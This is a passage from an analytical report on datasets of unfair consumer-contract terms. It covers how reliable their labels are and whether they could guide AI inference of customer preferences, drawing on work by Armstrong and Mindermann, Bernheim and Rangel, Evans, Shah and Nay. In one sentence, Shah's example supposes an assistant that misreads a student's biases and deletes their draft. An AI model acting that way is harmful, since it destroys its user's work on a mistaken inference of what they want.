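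The strongest models of late 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4o and o3-mini, might pass such a test, but no published study seems to have tried them on any of these corpora. The September 2026 study used recent models but made them answer in a single step, with the open models' reasoning switched off. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) comes closer, testing Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on nine LegalBench tasks, but none of these concerns unfair terms. The scores from 2023 to 2025 are a poor basis for guessing how well current models can judge a consumer contract.

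## How the corpora differ and what their labels can bear

Labels from different corpora aren't directly interchangeable, because the people who assigned them answered different questions about different units of text. In the table, "positive" means unfair, void, abusive or unfavourable, depending on which word the corpus uses.

| Corpus | Who judged | Question answered | Unit | Size | Share positive | Source of negatives | Legal force | Last update | Consumer's choice recorded |
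|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDETTE, original version | Project lawyers | Is it at least arguably unfair? | Sentence | 12,011 | 8.6% (11.0% without short fragments) | Rest of the same contracts | None | 2018, with larger versions since | No |
| Polish register | Specialised court | Does it grossly violate consumers' interests? | Clause | 7,786 | 100% | None | Binding, to a disputed extent, until April 2026 | April 2026 | No |
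| PAC | UOKiK's experts, some court rulings | Is it abusive? | Short text | 9,256 | 45% (32% in the test part) | Texts unlike the abusive ones, checked by experts | None of its own | 2022 | No |
| AGB-DE | Lawyers at consumer organisations | Could a consumer in Germany challenge it successfully? | Clause | 3,764 | 4.8% | Rest of the same contracts | None | 2024 | No |
| CLAB | National courts and authorities | Is the disputed term unfair? | Term | 7,649 | 76% | Mostly terms that survived a challenge | That of each decision | About 2000 | No |
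| UOKiK's decisions | President of UOKiK | Did the business break consumer law? | Decision | 530 in 2025 | Not counted | None | Binds the named business, subject to appeal | Continuing | No |
| ToS;DR | Volunteers | Does the passage match a standard statement? | Passage | Thousands | 32% of 130 privacy statements | Statements rated good or neutral | None | Continuing | No |
| ShopTC-100K | GPT-4o, with researchers | Is the financial term unfavourable? | Term | 1.8 million | About 0.5% | Rest of the same terms | None | 2025 | No |

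### Texts and businesses, but no choices

Every label in the table applies to a text or, in UOKiK's decisions, to a business. Braun and Matthes state in AGB-DE's documentation that the corpus contains no information about individuals.

UOKiK's decision on PayPal relates a little more directly to actual customers. According to UOKiK, PayPal used an unfair clause to change its contracts and told customers about new fees in the wrong form. It now has to refund the fees. If PayPal had told them properly, some customers would presumably have closed their accounts and others would have stayed and paid, but the refund doesn't require anyone to find out who would have left.

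The closest things to a record of preferences are the complaints that the CFPB collects and the angry reviews of the American hotel-booking agency, neither of which is in the table. Both come only from people who noticed a problem. To record a choice properly, a corpus would need the offer, the alternatives open to the person, the terms they saw and the option they took. Someone would also have to explain the clause to them and ask again to find out what they would have chosen if they had understood it. None of the eight collections has fields for this information.

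### Only contested clauses get a verdict

In early 2014 the Polish register had about 5,500 entries. Bilski found that nearly 650 of them, or 12%, were versions of one clause that sends disputes to the court where the business has its seat. In AGB-DE, only one of the 179 void clauses concerns the place of jurisdiction. German businesses a decade later may have used that clause less, but the difference probably also reflects which clauses were easy to sue over.

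The Polish Civil Code lists the clause expressly, so a claimant needed little argument. The procedure also ruled out settlements, so a business willing to drop the clause still ended up with a judgment against it. Bilski describes associations that searched standard terms for forbidden clauses and offered not to sue in return for money. *Wpływ stosowania klauzul niedozwolonych na ryzyko prawne przedsiębiorców*, a Polish article on the legal risk to businesses, dates a surge in entries to 2010 and names UOKiK and consumer organisations as especially active claimants.

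An unlisted clause is therefore not necessarily fair. A program that treats it as fair will learn to flag clauses that send disputes to a court in the wrong city, but will miss a subscription trap invented last year.

### Doubts settled in one direction

Lippi and colleagues graded every clause choosing a foreign law "potentially unfair" because the assessment depends on facts outside the clause, such as how much protection the chosen law offers. A clause therefore gets this label even when it moves a consumer from a weak home law to a more protective one.

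AGB-DE's lawyers settled doubtful cases for the consumer, and ToS;DR tells its curators to reject a suggestion from its software only if it is plainly wrong. The errors that result from such rules don't cancel out, because everyone who follows a rule makes the same ones. A majority vote will usually remove most of the random mistakes that individual lawyers make, but it will keep these shared errors, and a larger corpus will repeat them more often.

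### Context that changes the verdict

One entry in the Polish register reads, in translation, "This is possible only if the goods were not used…". Bilski quotes it as an example of an entry that nobody can understand on its own. If "this" means an exchange that the shop offers voluntarily, the condition is harmless. If it means a return that every customer has a legal right to make, the condition may restrict that right. The court presumably knew which was meant, but anyone training a program on the entry has only the fragment to work from.

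The Dropbox clause on San Francisco courts has the opposite problem, because it looks unfair until the next sentence gives an exception. Labeling larger units of text helps with both problems. At the extreme, a lawyer could give one verdict on each whole contract, so that the unit included everything relevant in the document. But AGB-DE would then have 93 labels instead of 3,764, and a program would have to infer which of about 40 clauses in a contract had led to the verdict.

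### Verdicts that age and stop at borders

Until 2014, a German rule barred shops from charging buyers for return postage on purchases of more than 40 euros. A clause that did this to the buyer of a 60-euro jumper would therefore have been correctly labelled "void" in 2013 and "valid" in 2015.

Braun and Matthes plan no updates to AGB-DE unless important mistakes are found. The Polish register had no procedure for deleting an entry, which Bilski criticised because economic and technological change had made some of the listed clauses much less harmful.

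Companies also vary their terms by region. When Lippi and colleagues collected their contracts, Twitter had one set of terms for EU residents and another for everyone else. CLAUDETTE contains the EU set, which has no clauses on arbitration, jurisdiction or choice of law. Its labels therefore don't cover the Twitter terms that a user in Brazil accepted.

If each label had a date and a country, users could exclude labels that no longer apply, but someone would still have to check how a court would rule on the same clause today.

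### The same detector on different contracts

The shares of positives in the table run from 0.5% to 100%, and a detector's precision depends on that share. Let $r$ be its recall, $f$ the share of fair clauses that it wrongly flags and $\pi$ the prevalence. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows how a detector with $r = 0.87$ and $f = 0.13$ would perform on 1,000 clauses at four levels of prevalence. These rates are illustrative, and no study of these corpora measured them as a pair.

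| Prevalence, and where it occurs | Unfair clauses | Caught | Fair clauses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (PAC's test part) | 320 | 278 | 88 | 76% |
| 11% (CLAUDETTE without fragments) | 110 | 96 | 116 | 45% |
| 4.8% (AGB-DE) | 48 | 42 | 124 | 25% |
| 0.5% (ShopTC-100K) | 5 | 4 | 129 | 3% |

An average AGB-DE contract has about 40 clauses, two of them void. The detector would flag about seven, of which five would be fair. A lawyer can check those seven in a few minutes, but a program that acted on every flag would be wrong three times in four. To restore 76% precision at AGB-DE's prevalence while catching as many void clauses, the detector would have to cut the share of fair clauses it flags from 13% to about 1.4%.

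In AGB-DE's own tests, GPT-3.5's precision fell with prevalence, from 0.13 on the reduced test set to 0.06 on the full one.

The calculation also assumes that $r$ and $f$ stay the same when the detector is used on different contracts. They probably won't for a detector tested on PAC, whose acceptable texts are mostly unlike the abusive ones. Whole contracts contain more acceptable clauses that look suspicious, so $f$ would rise and precision would fall further than it does in the table.

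### Correcting for wrong labels

Methods for learning from noisy labels assume that every clause has a true verdict, which the annotators sometimes got wrong. Let $a$ be the share of void clauses that the lawyers missed and $b$ the share of valid clauses that they marked by mistake. The share of clauses they marked, $m$, is then

$$m = (1-a)\pi + b(1-\pi), \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = \frac{m-b}{1-a-b}$$

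The same correction works for a single clause. If a classifier trained on the noisy labels estimates the probability that a lawyer would *mark* the clause, substituting that estimate for $m$ gives the probability that the clause is void.

Small error rates matter a lot when void clauses are rare. Suppose AGB-DE's lawyers missed 10% of the void clauses and, by giving consumers the benefit of the doubt, marked 2% of the valid ones as void. These rates are invented, but they don't seem high for lawyers who disagreed on 24% of clauses in their first round. The true share of void clauses would then be 3.2%, not the 4.8% marked void, and two in five of the marked clauses would be valid.

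The correction requires knowing $a$ and $b$. A second lawyer's opinion on a sample would show how often lawyers disagree, but not who is right. Court outcomes would be better evidence, but the two consumer organisations took legal action only over the clauses they considered worst, so their success rate would be a poor guide to doubtful ones.

The simple version also assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every clause, which is clearly false. A lawyer will seldom misapply the ban on excluding liability for negligent injury, but could easily misjudge what counts as "unreasonably long payment deadlines". Estimating a separate error rate for each legal rule would help, but the 179 void clauses would provide only a handful of examples for most rules.

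A harder problem is that some clauses may have no correct verdict. If German courts are split on a clause, neither "void" nor "valid" is exactly a labelling error. For such clauses it seems better to have several lawyers judge each one and to record the share who consider it void, so three out of five becomes a label of 0.6. This assumes that disagreement among the lawyers reflects disagreement among judges, which is less likely if all five work for consumer organisations.

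### Learning without confirmed negatives

The Polish register needs a different remedy because its problem is missing verdicts. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some positives are labeled and everything else could be positive or negative. They compare such data to medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have been tested. Similarly, a clause that isn't in the register may be fair or may never have come before a court.

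Most of these methods assume that every positive has the same chance $c$ of getting a label, as in the earlier correction for a hundred firms with the same unfair term. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 clauses match a register entry, and lawyers who read a sample in full conclude that 5% of all the clauses are unfair. Then

$$c = \frac{0.005}{0.05} = 0.1$$

and dividing by $c$ turns a classifier output of 0.07 into a 70% chance that the clause is unfair. Even if nobody knows $c$, the classifier still ranks the clauses in the right order, as Bekker and Davis point out. That is enough for an official who starts with the most suspicious clauses and works down.

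*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes methods for estimating the share of positives without having lawyers read a sample. These methods commonly assume that every positive is equally likely to be labelled, so that labelled positives resemble unlabelled ones. On that assumption, about 12% of all unfair clauses in Polish contracts in 2014 would have concerned the location of the court, which is hard to believe.

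A more realistic assumption is that the chance of a label depends on the clause. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled examples may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive, just as patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor. They write the chance as a function $e(x)$ and build it into the training. In the earlier example of mortgage and gym terms, each listed mortgage term stands for five unfair terms and each listed gym term for a hundred. The training gives the listed gym term a weight of 100 as a positive example and −99 as a negative one. The negative weight corrects for the 99 other unfair gym terms that the training counts as fair.

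Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for such bias improved classifiers even when the labelling mechanism was unknown, although this takes further assumptions. Allowing for this bias can't help with a kind of clause that no authority ever challenges, because $e(x)$ is zero and there are no listed examples to give more weight to.

One could also assume that unfair clauses are less likely to be listed the more they resemble fair ones. The ranking then stays correct, and an unlisted clause that scores below every listed one is probably fair. The assumption fits the court-location clause, which was obviously forbidden and very often challenged. It fits mortgages linked to the Swiss franc less well, because borrowers have a strong reason to sue over a doubtful clause when a thirty-year loan depends on it.

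All these methods assume that a clause with a positive label is unfair. That is reasonable for a final judgment in the Polish register, but not for a CLAUDETTE grade of 2 or an AGB-DE forecast. In those two corpora, lawyers also read the clauses they left unmarked, so correcting for wrong labels is more useful there. Neither approach helps much with PAC, which mainly lacks acceptable clauses that look abusive. Someone would have to go back to the contracts to collect them.

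## How labelled mistakes could enter the inference of preferences

Even a perfectly labelled corpus would contain judgments about clauses, whereas a program that infers preferences works from choices, so someone has to decide how a label should change the program's model of the person who chose. To separate that problem from the reliability of the labels, the discussion below assumes for now that a label reliably marks a clause customers overlook, although a finding of unfairness doesn't establish that.

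Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The program is given only $\pi$ and searches for a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given the right planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. So a program given a complete description of what someone would do in every situation still couldn't rule out any reward function. Here are three especially crude pairs of planner and reward function that always fit, applied to a user who accepts Academia.edu's terms.

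| Planner | Reward function | Resulting account of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted exactly this, termination clause included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hated accepting, and always does what they hate |
| Ignores rewards and follows $\pi$ | 0 for everything | Has no preferences |

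More observation can't refute any of these accounts, because each predicts every action correctly. The practical danger is regret, the difference between the value a person could have had and the value they get. Whatever a program does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

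The usual remedy when many theories fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can recover $\pi$ with one short instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$". No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$.
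2. Each crude pair is a program for $\pi$ with a line or two added, such as "return 1 if $\pi$ would take this action, otherwise 0".
3. The crude pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

Anchoring illustrates what the fourth step involves. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include that difference and thousands like it. Choosing a pair also requires deciding whose idea of rationality to use, since people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

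The fourth step is a qualitative argument, and the paper states its conclusion as a conjecture. A second result doesn't depend on that argument. Reversing the sign of both parts of the reasonable pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they seemed to want and is systematically bad at getting it. The behaviour is identical, and the description is only one short instruction longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a customer who likes low fees and usually finds them from one who likes high fees and usually fails to find them.

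Armstrong and Mindermann accept the technical objection that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0", but the designer would already have to know the true pair.

The remaining option is to add normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions could draw on how someone reached a decision. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, but someone who could see her calculation and knew what its parts stood for could tell which explanation is right. For contracts, a log showing that a customer never opened the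 terms is modest evidence of the same kind.

The paper also applies its formalism to manipulative advertisements, which lead people to buy products and lead a naive program to conclude that they like them. Under its definition, an action "overrides" someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. Hiding a fee in small print fits that definition well and is close to the idea of an exploited error. However, computing the regret requires the reward function, which is what the program is trying to infer. The definition is also very broad, since it covers any failure to make the person perfectly rational. A shop that doesn't talk a hasty customer out of a bad purchase would also be overriding their reward function. Unfair-terms law uses a narrower test, based on what a business dealing fairly could expect a consumer to agree to. This test is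 also a normative assumption, but it has already been written down.

### A cheap offer with a bad clause

In an invented example, a customer chooses between two versions of a service. Offer A costs 1 unit less than offer B but contains a bad clause, and avoiding the clause is worth $v$ units to the customer. The customer notices the clause with probability $a$. Someone who notices it compares a saving of 1 with a loss of $v$, and someone who doesn't sees only the saving. With some randomness in each choice, the share of customers who take A is

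$$P(A) = a \, s(1-v) + (1-a) \, s(1), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $s$ turns an advantage into a probability. It is 0.5 when the offers seem equally good and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows.

Suppose 73% of customers take A. The formula gives this share if everyone notices the clause and nobody minds it ($a = 1$, $v = 0$), because $s(1) \approx 0.73$. It gives the same share if nobody notices the clause ($a = 0$), whatever the value of $v$, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures alone how much customers would mind the clause if they noticed it.

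Other choice rates pose a similar problem. A rate of 61% could mean that all customers notice the clause and mind it slightly ($a = 1$, $v \approx 0.56$), that half notice it and mind it about twice as much ($v \approx 1.05$), or that a fifth notice it and hate it ($v = 3$).

A label recording that customers overlook the clause rules out the first explanation of the 73%. It sets $a$ to 0, which removes $v$ from the formula. The choices are therefore no evidence that customers accept the clause, but the label doesn't show that they would object to it.

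Finding $v$ requires a different observation. If the seller displays the clause so clearly that everyone notices it, and only 12% then take A, the formula becomes $s(1-v) = 0.12$ and $v$ is about 3. A customer who overlooks the clause and takes A therefore saves 1 unit but loses 3, a net loss of 2.

That figure is uncertain. If one customer in ten misses even the clear display, the same 12% implies a $v$ of about 3.9. A frightening display could also change how people feel about the clause, not just whether they see it. Customers may also differ from one another. If one in six doesn't mind the clause at all and the rest would never knowingly accept it, 12% will still take A, but a program that used $v = 3$ would be wrong about every customer.

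The formula also depends on two normative assumptions, that people like paying less and that they usually choose what seems better to them. Reversing both, as in the argument about signs, leaves every number in the example the same.

### Three uses of a label

A program could use a label to discard the choice, to adjust its planner, or to change the reward function directly.

| Use | Assumption | Effect of a wrong label |
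|---|---|---|
| Discard the choice | The customer misperceived what was on offer | Deletes a real preference, and can create false certainty |
| Fit the planner | Customers overlook similar clauses equally often | Distorts estimates for other clauses as well |
| Penalise the clause in the reward | Customers dislike it, by a known amount | Makes the program avoid something the customer doesn't mind |

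The first has a well-developed theory. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a welfare economics that relies on people's choices even when those choices conflict. It describes each choice by the options available and the surrounding conditions, such as how the information was presented. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. A customer who takes A when the clause is in small print and B when it is in bold has therefore not ranked the two.

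The theory allows an economist to delete choices from the evidence, most clearly when the person was wrong about what the options were. The person may have been inattentive, forgotten a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors wanted to be hit. Once the economist deletes the small-print choice, the customer's remaining choice ranks B above A.

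Under their definition, a choice is a mistake only if the person made it in a suspect situation and their choices in situations that aren't suspect contradict it. A label alone therefore can't establish a mistake. For example, a customer who overlooks the clause and takes A, then later reads the clause and takes A again, has made no mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel also want evidence about how the person processed information, such as simple tests of knowledge, the person's own statement that they had misunderstood, or even brain scans. A court's ruling on the wording is weaker evidence than any of these. It could perhaps justify what they call a "provisionally suspect" classification, which lets others check how much the conclusions change when they restore the deleted choices.

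Discarding the choices made with the small print can change the estimate of $v$ considerably. Suppose a program has 900 such choices, of which 73% are for A, and 100 made with the clear display, of which 12% are for A. If it pools them all and assumes that everyone noticed the clause, it estimates $v$ at about 0.3. If it discards the 900, it estimates $v$ at about 3. But if the seller never displayed the clause clearly, discarding leaves no data to estimate from. This is probably the usual case, since a business that profits from small print has little reason to test a clear display.

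Wrongly labelling a choice as a mistake wastes data and can also distort the inferred preference. Suppose a customer chose A and later chose B, understanding the clause both times but feeling differently about it on different days. Deleting the first choice would make the customer appear to clearly prefer B, even though their preferences conflicted.

The theory's caution also means that it sometimes can't rank options at all, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out. That paper instead assumes a specific model of limited attention and shows that, if the model is right, ordinary noisy choices are enough to identify what is better for the person.

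Fitting the planner relies on this idea. Suppose we know from the clear display that $v$ is 3 for one labelled clause, and that 61% of customers take A under ordinary conditions. The formula then gives $a = 0.2$, so one customer in five notices the clause. The program can apply that rate to a second labelled clause, in a contract that 66% of customers accept for the same saving, and estimate $v$ at about 1.5. If it assumed full attention, it would estimate 0.34.

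This large correction depends on one number, which makes it fragile. If two in five customers notice the second clause, the true $v$ is about 0.8. If the label is wrong and everyone notices, the true $v$ is 0.34, and the program has overestimated the harm more than fourfold. A mislabelled clause used to estimate $a$ also affects every clause to which the program applies that estimate.

Penalising the clause in the reward function is the easiest to build. With $y = 1$ for a labelled clause, the program might use

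$$R = -\text{price} - \lambda y$$

and pay up to $\lambda$ more to avoid the clause. Nothing in a court's decision supplies $\lambda$. The buyer of 30-euro headphones who would hardly pay a cent to remove an unfair jurisdiction clause gets the same penalty as someone about to lose a bank balance. Meanwhile a lawful charge for returns gets no penalty, even for the customer who sends back half of what they order.

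A more careful designer would treat $\lambda$ as a first guess at $v$ and let the customer's choices correct it. This works when people notice the clause. But when they don't ($a = 0$), $v$ isn't in the formula, so their choices can't change the guess, however many sales the program observes.

Discarding choices labelled as mistakes therefore seems the best default, given the current quality of the labels. This approach uses a label only as evidence that a choice is unreliable, and relies on better evidence to infer what the customer wants.

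### What programs needed in order to learn biases

Researchers have tried to infer preferences and biases together, so far mostly in small simulated worlds. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. An agent walks towards the café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A standard program infers that the agent likes doughnuts best or walks at random.

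Their program could also account for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, \$100 today beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth \$55 now, but \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are \$3.44 and \$3.23. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this reversal, so it sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route around the doughnut shop.

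In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and took the detour the third time. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a program that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues rightly present this as agreement, but the margin of error was seven points either way, so the people may have been evenly split.

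The case of the closed noodle shop is closer to contracts. An agent who passes it and eats at the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The walk suggests a liking for noodles if the program assumes the agent believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if the agent knew it was closed. Similarly, what can be inferred from a customer's click depends on what the customer believed about the contract.

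All of this depended on a list of possible biases that the researchers wrote in advance. They judged the program by whether its conclusions matched people's, so the test relies on normative assumptions that people share. They describe finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming a list of them. To show how a wrong list can mislead a program, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that knows only about impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant relying on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

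They therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner, using data from simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned.

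| Help the program received | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| A planner trained to be optimal first, then adjusted to the agent | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption that the agent is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption that the agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| No known rewards and no rational starting point | 2.6% |

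The last row shows the underdetermination result in practice. The same program was still the best at predicting behaviour. On new maps, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the program with known rewards and 64% for the one with a rational starting point. A company could test a preference model on held-out purchases, get excellent scores and still have learned almost nothing about what its customers want.

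One of the two successful programs needed to be given what the agent wanted in seven cases out of eight, and the other needed to start from the assumption that the agent was nearly rational. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that a neural network is a clumsy planner. When the agents had no noise, an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality beat both learned ones for every bias, scoring 87.5% to 98.9% of the maximum. But that advantage disappeared for most of the noisy agents, and for two kinds the exact planner's score fell below 9%. The results for noisy agents seem more relevant to contracts, since human choices are noisy.

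Either kind of help would be hard to get for contracts. Known rewards would require data on how much people mind each of a large set of clauses, which none of the corpora contains. Assuming that people are nearly rational is a poor starting point for small print that most of them never open. Both learned planners also relied on each agent planning the same way on every map, but a shopper who checks delivery fees carefully may never look at a jurisdiction clause.

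Biases can also help a program infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) has an example in which a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its path doesn't show which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A program given information about the optimism can therefore infer more from the biased agent than from the rational one. This is a demanding condition, because the program needs that information beforehand, and a label would have to provide it.

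### Law as training data

A broader version of the idea is to teach AI systems about human values from law in general. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that law-making turns vague goals into readable directives, and that public law is a store of "democratically endorsed values" attached to specific actions and circumstances. He argues that surveys and developers' own beliefs lack an authoritative way of combining people's preferences. Law also offers answers that can be checked, ultimately against a court opinion and otherwise with legal experts. The corpora of unfair terms draw on the same two kinds of source, with Polish judges supplying one corpus and CLAUDETTE's lawyers the other.

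In an early experiment, Nay (2023) used court opinions to test whether language models understood fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in another person's interests. OpenAI's latest model at the time was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a GPT-3 model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. He described the work as a first step towards "reinforcement learning with legal feedback", in which legal judgments would help train a model's behaviour. Testing a model's understanding is much less than training its behaviour, but the rapid improvement suggests that a lack of legal knowledge won't be the main obstacle.

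Nay (2025), in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, applies the proposal to AI agents. As in the earlier version, he would use contracts and legal standards to align an AI system with a particular person, and public law to align it with society. The rules on unfair terms seem to serve mostly the second purpose. They record what a legislature or court thinks businesses may do to consumers in general, so they are better evidence of a shared standard than of what one customer wants.

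Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has had political power. Consumer contract law is also limited in scope. The directive mostly does not regulate prices, so a program that learned about exploitation only from this law would learn nothing about overcharging, and might even infer that it is acceptable.

Understanding a value also doesn't make a system act on it. *Learning societal values from law*, an online version of the proposal, would leave lawmaking to humans and use AI to interpret the law. In a discussion of this version, one defender agreed that getting an advanced system to care about goals it understands is perhaps the hardest part of alignment. This is less of a problem for a program that infers preferences, because its designer decides how to use the labels. The designer must still choose between discarding, fitting and penalising, and the law doesn't determine which is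 right.

In recent work on "legal alignment", *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use law: as rules for an AI system to follow, as a source of methods for interpreting instructions, and as a model for relationships of trust. It presents law as a lower bound, since law covers only some of what a community values and is often ambiguous or disputed. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for a "law-first" approach and describes earlier writers as treating law like an umpire that calls foul on an AI system. Law used this way is helpful, but it doesn't show what a particular person prefers.

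Kolt and colleagues also warn that strict compliance with law can be harmful. A shopping program that never accepted an unfair term, for example, would be less flexible than the directive, which lets a consumer knowingly keep one.

The survey mentions one direct link between consumer contracts and the training of AI. The original constitution for Claude, the list of principles Anthropic used to train the model, included some based on Apple's terms of service, but the revised constitution doesn't. Terms of service are a slightly odd source of values, since a company writes them largely to protect itself.

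None of the experiments described here trained a preference model on unfair terms. Evans and Shah used simulated walkers, and Nay used court opinions on fiduciary duty. The detectors trained for CLAUDETTE, PAC and AGB-DE classify clauses but do not model the people who accepted them.

The most promising legal idea for such a model may come from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. As Kolt and colleagues explain, an agent sometimes has to ask the principal for clarification. A shopping assistant following that rule could use a detector to find a suspicious clause, show it to the customer in plain words along with the price difference, and ask which offer they prefer. The label would then only have to be accurate enough to justify asking, and the customer's answer would record a choice made with the clause clearly displayed, which the sales figures lack.

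## What a finding of unfairness says about the person who signed

Without the customer's answer, a program would have to infer the mistake from the verdict on the clause. The inference needs four premises:

1. The clause is unfair.
2. The consumer accepted it.
3. The consumer would have refused if they had known about the clause and thought about it.
4. The business gained because the consumer accepted instead of refusing.

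A consumer's acceptance of a clause was an exploited error if the clause was unfair, the consumer accepted it but would have refused it without the error, and the business gained from it. A label is evidence that the clause is unfair, and a click or signature shows that the consumer accepted something. None of the corpora shows that the consumer would have refused, and only some enforcement decisions show what the business gained.

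A defender of the inference could reply that a label doesn't have to prove an error, only make one likely. That is reasonable, but the doubts about each premise multiply. Suppose that 90% of labels are right, 95% of the people who accept an unfair clause overlook it, 25% of those people would have refused, and the business gained in 80% of those cases. These numbers are invented, and each share applies only to the cases left by the one before. The share of labelled acceptances that are exploited errors is then

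$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

Better evidence that people overlook clauses would hardly help, since raising that figure from 95% to 100% only brings the result to 18%. If 75% would have refused instead of 25%, the result would be 51%. So the inference depends mostly on how many people would have refused, which is also the number researchers know least about.

### Accepting a contract with the clause in it

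Consumers accept contracts as a whole, which may not mean that they accept each clause. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, quote the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought that people specifically agree only to the type of deal and the few terms they bargained over, and give "blanket assent" to any other terms that aren't unreasonable or indecent. On this view, people who clicked "accept" never agreed to an unfair clause, so they can't have accepted it by mistake. Many non-lawyers seem to hold a milder version of this view. According to Wilkinson-Ryan, who studies the psychology of contracts, most people see consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated ones.

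The best reply is that the customer still chose the package, and choosing a package can be a mistake. That seems right, but the inference then requires more. Let $s$ be how much better the contract without the clause is for the customer than their next best option, and let $v$ be how much worse the clause makes the contract for them. They would strike out the clause whenever $v > 0$ if they could do so without giving anything up, but they would refuse the contract only if $v > s$.

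If a broadband contract is worth 60 euros a year more to a customer than the next best one but contains a clause that costs them 8 euros, the customer should still sign, even though they dislike the clause and would have negotiated it away. The good-faith test in *Aziz* is whether the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations, so a finding of unfairness is at best evidence that $v$ is above zero and shows nothing about $s$.

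If every provider uses the same clause, even a customer who hates it may have no better option than to sign. The business then gains from its market power, and the customer has made no mistake. European law protects consumers because they have both less bargaining power and less knowledge than businesses, but only the lack of knowledge leads to errors. An unfairness label doesn't record which weakness led the consumer to sign.

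### How few people read the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. It found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and that most of those read no more than a small part of it. A 2009 version of the study, with a smaller sample, counted anyone who had the agreement open for at least one second, so the share who actually read it must be lower still.

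Making the terms harder to miss does little to get people to read them. In a separate study that Ayres and Schwartz cite, Marotta-Wurgler compared websites where buyers must click "I agree" next to a link to the terms with those where they can buy without seeing a prominent link. The click increased reading by only 0.36%. The software company PC Pitstop once offered a reward in its licence agreement, and four months passed before anyone claimed the \$1,000.

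This is strong evidence that people overlook clauses, at least when they buy software, but weaker evidence that they are making a mistake. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the agreements of small companies and of companies offering freeware, which suggests that some people skip a well-known company's terms because they trust it. Someone who saves half an hour of reading on each of 100 contracts and loses 50 euros to a clause in one of them has probably made good use of their time.

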